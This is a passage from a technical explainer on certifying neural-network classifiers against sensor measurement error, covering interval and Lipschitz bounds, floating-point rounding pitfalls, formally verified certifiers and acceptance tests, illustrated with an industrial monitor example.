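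The disadvantage is that the number of interval combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing the ranges of 20 sensors into ten intervals each gives 10²⁰ combinations in the first layer alone. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave the implementation to future work, so no experiments yet show how tight the probabilities are.

For small networks, an engineer can get a similar guarantee by combining an interval proof with the probability that the true values lie in the box. For thermometer errors within ± 2 °C, CROWN certifies A for any gauge error smaller than 5 kPa. The error of the gauge just described stays within that limit with a probability of at least 99.86%, so the network would predict A for the true values at least that often.

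### When to use each method

The choice depends mainly on what the engineer knows about the errors and whether the decision needs a proof:

| Method | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | The errors have firm limits but an unknown distribution or dependence, few inputs are uncertain, and the decision needs a proof |
| First-order propagation | There are many small errors with known covariances, the network is nearly linear over their range, and the result must be fast |
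| Monte Carlo sampling | The distributions are well established, and the network or its preprocessing is too complicated for the other methods |
| Probability boxes | Some errors have only limits while others have known distributions, and few inputs are uncertain |

Monte Carlo sampling is a poor choice for very rare errors, because estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million trials. But it works on almost any software, including preprocessing like that of the satellite reaction-wheel study, because it needs only the final output.

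An engineer can also use the methods in sequence. If interval bounds certify a class, sampling within the same limits can't produce a different one. If a search finds a point where the class changes, sampling can estimate how likely such inputs are, as it did for the ± 6 kPa gauge (8%). That estimate is only as reliable as the assumed distribution, so the engineer should repeat the calculation with other plausible distributions and with shared errors before relying on it.

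## Checking the computation and knowing what it does not guarantee

A certified decision guarantees that the network would predict the certified class for the true input, provided that the true input lies in the input box and the deployed network computes the function that the program analysed. For the monitor's reading of 60 ± 2 °C and 110 ± 2 kPa, CROWN certifies class A. So if the true temperature and pressure are within those limits, perfect sensors would have led to the same prediction. The certificate does not guarantee that the equipment is actually in state A.

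### Whether the deployed network is the analysed one

An engineer may train a network in one program, export it to a file for verification and run a third version in the monitor. George and colleagues list common ways such versions differ, including in their number formats, their padding at the edges of an image and their preprocessing. If the verified version differs from the one in the monitor, a valid proof about the first doesn't apply to the second.

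Suppose an update changes the pressure formula from (p − 100)/20 to (p − 106)/20 in the monitor but not in the verification program. At 110 kPa, the monitor's network receives 0.2 instead of 0.5 and outputs C, while the program still certifies A. Comparing the certified class with the monitor's output exposes this mismatch, but would miss one that changes the class only at other points in the box.

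### Rounding

Computers also round the results of arithmetic. Float32, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, so rounding changes the result of one operation by up to about 6 parts in 100 million. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that this matters both in calculating the bounds and in the network's own calculation.

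Directed rounding keeps rounding error from narrowing the bounds by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Rounding to the nearest stored number can instead raise a lower limit or reduce an upper one. For example, the monitor's lower limit of 0.8 has no exact binary form, and the nearest float32 number is about 0.800000012, so the interval would exclude 0.8 itself. Directed rounding stores the next number down, about 0.799999952.

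Directed rounding gives sound bounds on what the network would output in exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds too. Murray uses a standard limit on the error in a neuron's weighted sum of n inputs:

error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ |wⱼxⱼ|,

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. (A further term covers numbers too small to store accurately.) Each layer passes on the errors from earlier layers and adds its own. For the monitor, the total error in A's margin over C is less than two millionths, and the margin is never below 0.3. With 1,000 inputs, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.00006, which could matter if the terms are large and the margin is small.

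Cases very close to a boundary may have no single right answer. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2026 verification competition had to specify the software version and the type of processor used to check counterexamples, because numerical details can change the result. An engineer can avoid such cases by certifying a class only if the lower limit of every margin exceeds the possible rounding error, not just zero.

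### The order of additions

In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the order of addition can change the result. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that splits a sum into parts may add the terms in an order that depends on the software library or on how many inputs it processes together, and the order can vary from run to run.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove what interval arithmetic with directed rounding does and doesn't cover in this situation:

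- An interval computed in one order contains the exact sum and the rounded result for that same order.
- If the hardware may use any order, there are sums whose rounded result can fall outside the interval.
- Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the lowest possible result, so it isn't a safe way to find the lower limit.

They show that the same problem affects zonotopes and CROWN.

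One of their examples is a neuron that adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it again. In that order nothing needs rounding, so the interval is [512, 512]. If the hardware starts with 2²⁴, each 1 is rounded away and the result is 0. The error limit that Murray uses holds for any order, and here it gives 512 ± 1,028, which is very wide but contains 0.

Szász and colleagues built neurons like this into a classifier of handwritten digits as hidden triggers. The altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. One network switched between these results when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time instead of one. All ten verifier set-ups missed the trigger that depended on number precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of addition. That last trigger never activated in the eight environments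 tested, though a different order would activate it.

Ordinary networks seem much safer than these, which were designed to deceive. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only for input changes of about two millionths or less. At the sizes researchers normally test, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy hardly changed, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates became false. Rounding is therefore a small risk for an engineer who trained the network and knows that its internal values are moderate, but a network from an untrusted source needs a proof that accounts for rounding errors.

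One way to get such a proof is to fix the order of additions in the deployed software and compute the intervals in the same order, with the same precision and rounding. Hwang and colleagues also assume a fixed left-to-right order in their theorem about stored numbers. Another way is to analyse the program code, including its arithmetic, but this is still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for 912 problems. In one configuration, the tool ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but left 750 undecided. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

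### Formally verified certifiers

The program that issues certificates may have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) addresses this with a certifier written in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification.

Their certifier uses Lipschitz constants instead of intervals. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a margin can change. If the input moves by a distance ε, the margin falls by at most L·ε, so the class is certain if every margin at the reading is greater than L·ε. The program finds L by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance.

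The smallest circle around the monitor's input box has a radius of √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.224. The first layer can stretch distances by √2. The comparison of A with C can stretch them by another √2, and the comparison of A with B by 2. The results are:

| Margin | Value at the reading | L | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 2.83 | 0.63 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 |

Both margins stay positive, so this method certifies A where plain IBP does not.

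The Dafny proof shows that if the program certifies an output, every input within ε gets the same class, provided the network computes in exact arithmetic. The program uses exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without added constants. The monitor adds 0.5 to C's logit, so covering it would require an extension that Tobler and colleagues call straightforward.

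They also found serious bugs in an earlier, unverified certifier. It added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which made L far too small for networks with small weights. For one network that classifies digits, it reported 98.42% of test images as both correctly classified and certified, but the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Another bug made it certify any output in which all the logits were equal.

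Verification reduced precision only slightly. On a properly trained digit classifier, the verified program certified 95.74% of images and the unverified one 95.76%. But computing L for a classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10) took 19 hours.

Murray's later method reduces that to 20 seconds. It also allows for rounding in the network by requiring each margin to exceed L·ε plus the possible rounding error. Allowing for rounding lowered the share of certified images from 95.7% to 95.5% for digits and from 46.1% to 18.9% for photographs. Using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised the share for photographs to 33.0%. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

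### When the true input is outside the box

A certificate assumes that the true input lies in the box formed by the input intervals. If each interval has 95% coverage, their joint coverage may be well below 95%. Even if the boxes have 95% coverage over all readings, coverage may be lower over the certified ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 boxes miss the true input and the program certifies 400 readings. In the worst case, all 50 misses are among those 400, so the assumption is false for one certificate in eight.

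A true value outside the input interval doesn't always change the class. At 60 °C, the monitor's network outputs A for every pressure between 105 and 120 kPa, so it would still output A if the true pressure were 113 kPa. But the proof covers only 108 to 112 kPa, and an engineer who wants to include 113 kPa has to widen the pressure interval and run the program again.

Sensor faults are more dangerous because the program can't detect them. Suppose a blocked pipe holds the gauge's reading at 110 kPa while the true pressure falls to 102 kPa. The network would output C for the true values, but the program keeps certifying A for every new reading. Detecting the fault requires other evidence, such as a second gauge or an alarm for readings that never change.

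### A stable class can be wrong

A network that ignores its inputs and always outputs logits of 1 for A and 0 for B and C has margins of exactly 1 over any input box, so even IBP certifies A for every reading, however poor the sensors are. If the equipment is in state A 60% of the time, the network is wrong 40% of the time and has a valid certificate for each wrong answer.

Real networks have a milder form of the same problem. One of Murray's networks classifies records from a particle physics task with 28 continuous features. In exact arithmetic, the method certified 82.9% of 500,000 test records, but only 62.7% of the records were both certified and correctly classified, so almost a quarter of the certified predictions were wrong. The certified share was also higher than the network's accuracy of 71.9%. Certified accuracy therefore counts only predictions that are both certified and correct,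 because otherwise the network that always outputs A would score 100%.

A certificate also doesn't show that a reading resembles the training data, because the calculation uses only the weights and the input box. Suppose the monitor's training temperatures ran from 40 to 80 °C and the thermometer now reads 300 ± 2 °C, with the pressure still at 110 ± 2 kPa. A's margin over C doesn't depend on temperature here, so CROWN gives the same range, [0.3, 0.7], and certifies A. The softmax score for A rises from 51% to 62%. The monitor needs a separate check that each reading lies within the conditions covered by its training data.

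Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates can give users a false sense of security. Their concern is that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, for the wrong class. They conclude that the only reliable information a practitioner can act on is the absence of a certificate. They accept the reply that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect the word "guarantee" to make people neglect other safeguards.

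Their conclusion about the absence of a certificate is too strong for measurement error. An attacker can ignore the chosen ε, but a sensor's half-width comes from evidence about the instrument. With a certificate, the engineer knows that no error within the specification could have changed the class, which is useful even if the class is wrong. The warning about wording does apply, because an operator who sees "A (certified)" may well believe that the equipment is in state A. The label "A, unaffected by sensor errors within ±2 °C and ±2 kPa" is longer but accurate.

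### Acceptance tests

Even leading verifiers have had bugs that produced false proofs. *SoundnessBench* describes one in a library that two of them shared, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The library assumed that average-pooling windows always sit edge to edge. On a network where they didn't, both programs "proved" all nine properties that the researchers knew to be false. An engineer should therefore test the whole system, on the hardware that will run it, before relying on its certificates:

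1. Repeat the earlier sampling test on the deployed network, adding points found by an adversarial search. ACT, a program in the 2026 competition, also checks that sampled values stay within the bounds.
2. Repeat the earlier test with every half-width set to 0. With directed rounding, the limits should enclose the network's ordinary output very closely instead of matching it exactly.
3. Widen the input box. No output interval from IBP may become narrower. Intervals that never change are suspicious too, because leaving batch normalisation in training mode can cause this.
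4. Try boxes in which the class is known to change or two classes tie. The program must not certify them. At exactly 55 °C and 110 kPa, for example, the monitor's logits for A and B are equal, so even a box of zero width must stay uncertified.
5. Run a set of labelled readings that played no part in training. Report the fractions that are certified, ambiguous and undecided, and split the certified ones into correct and wrong.

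Passing the first test doesn't prove that the bounds are sound. Searches with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps did not find the counterexamples in *SoundnessBench*.

CROWN can fail the widening test without having a bug. A common rule sets α to 1 if a ReLU's input interval extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. Widening the interval from [−1, 1.1] to [−1.2, 1.1] then raises the computed lower limit of the ReLU's output from −1 to 0, although both limits are sound.

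The fractions in the last test also limit the possible share of readings with a stable class. For Murray's photograph classifier, the exact-arithmetic method certified 46.1% of the test images, and attacks changed the class of at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were undecided, so the share of images with a stable class is between 46.1% and 66.6%.
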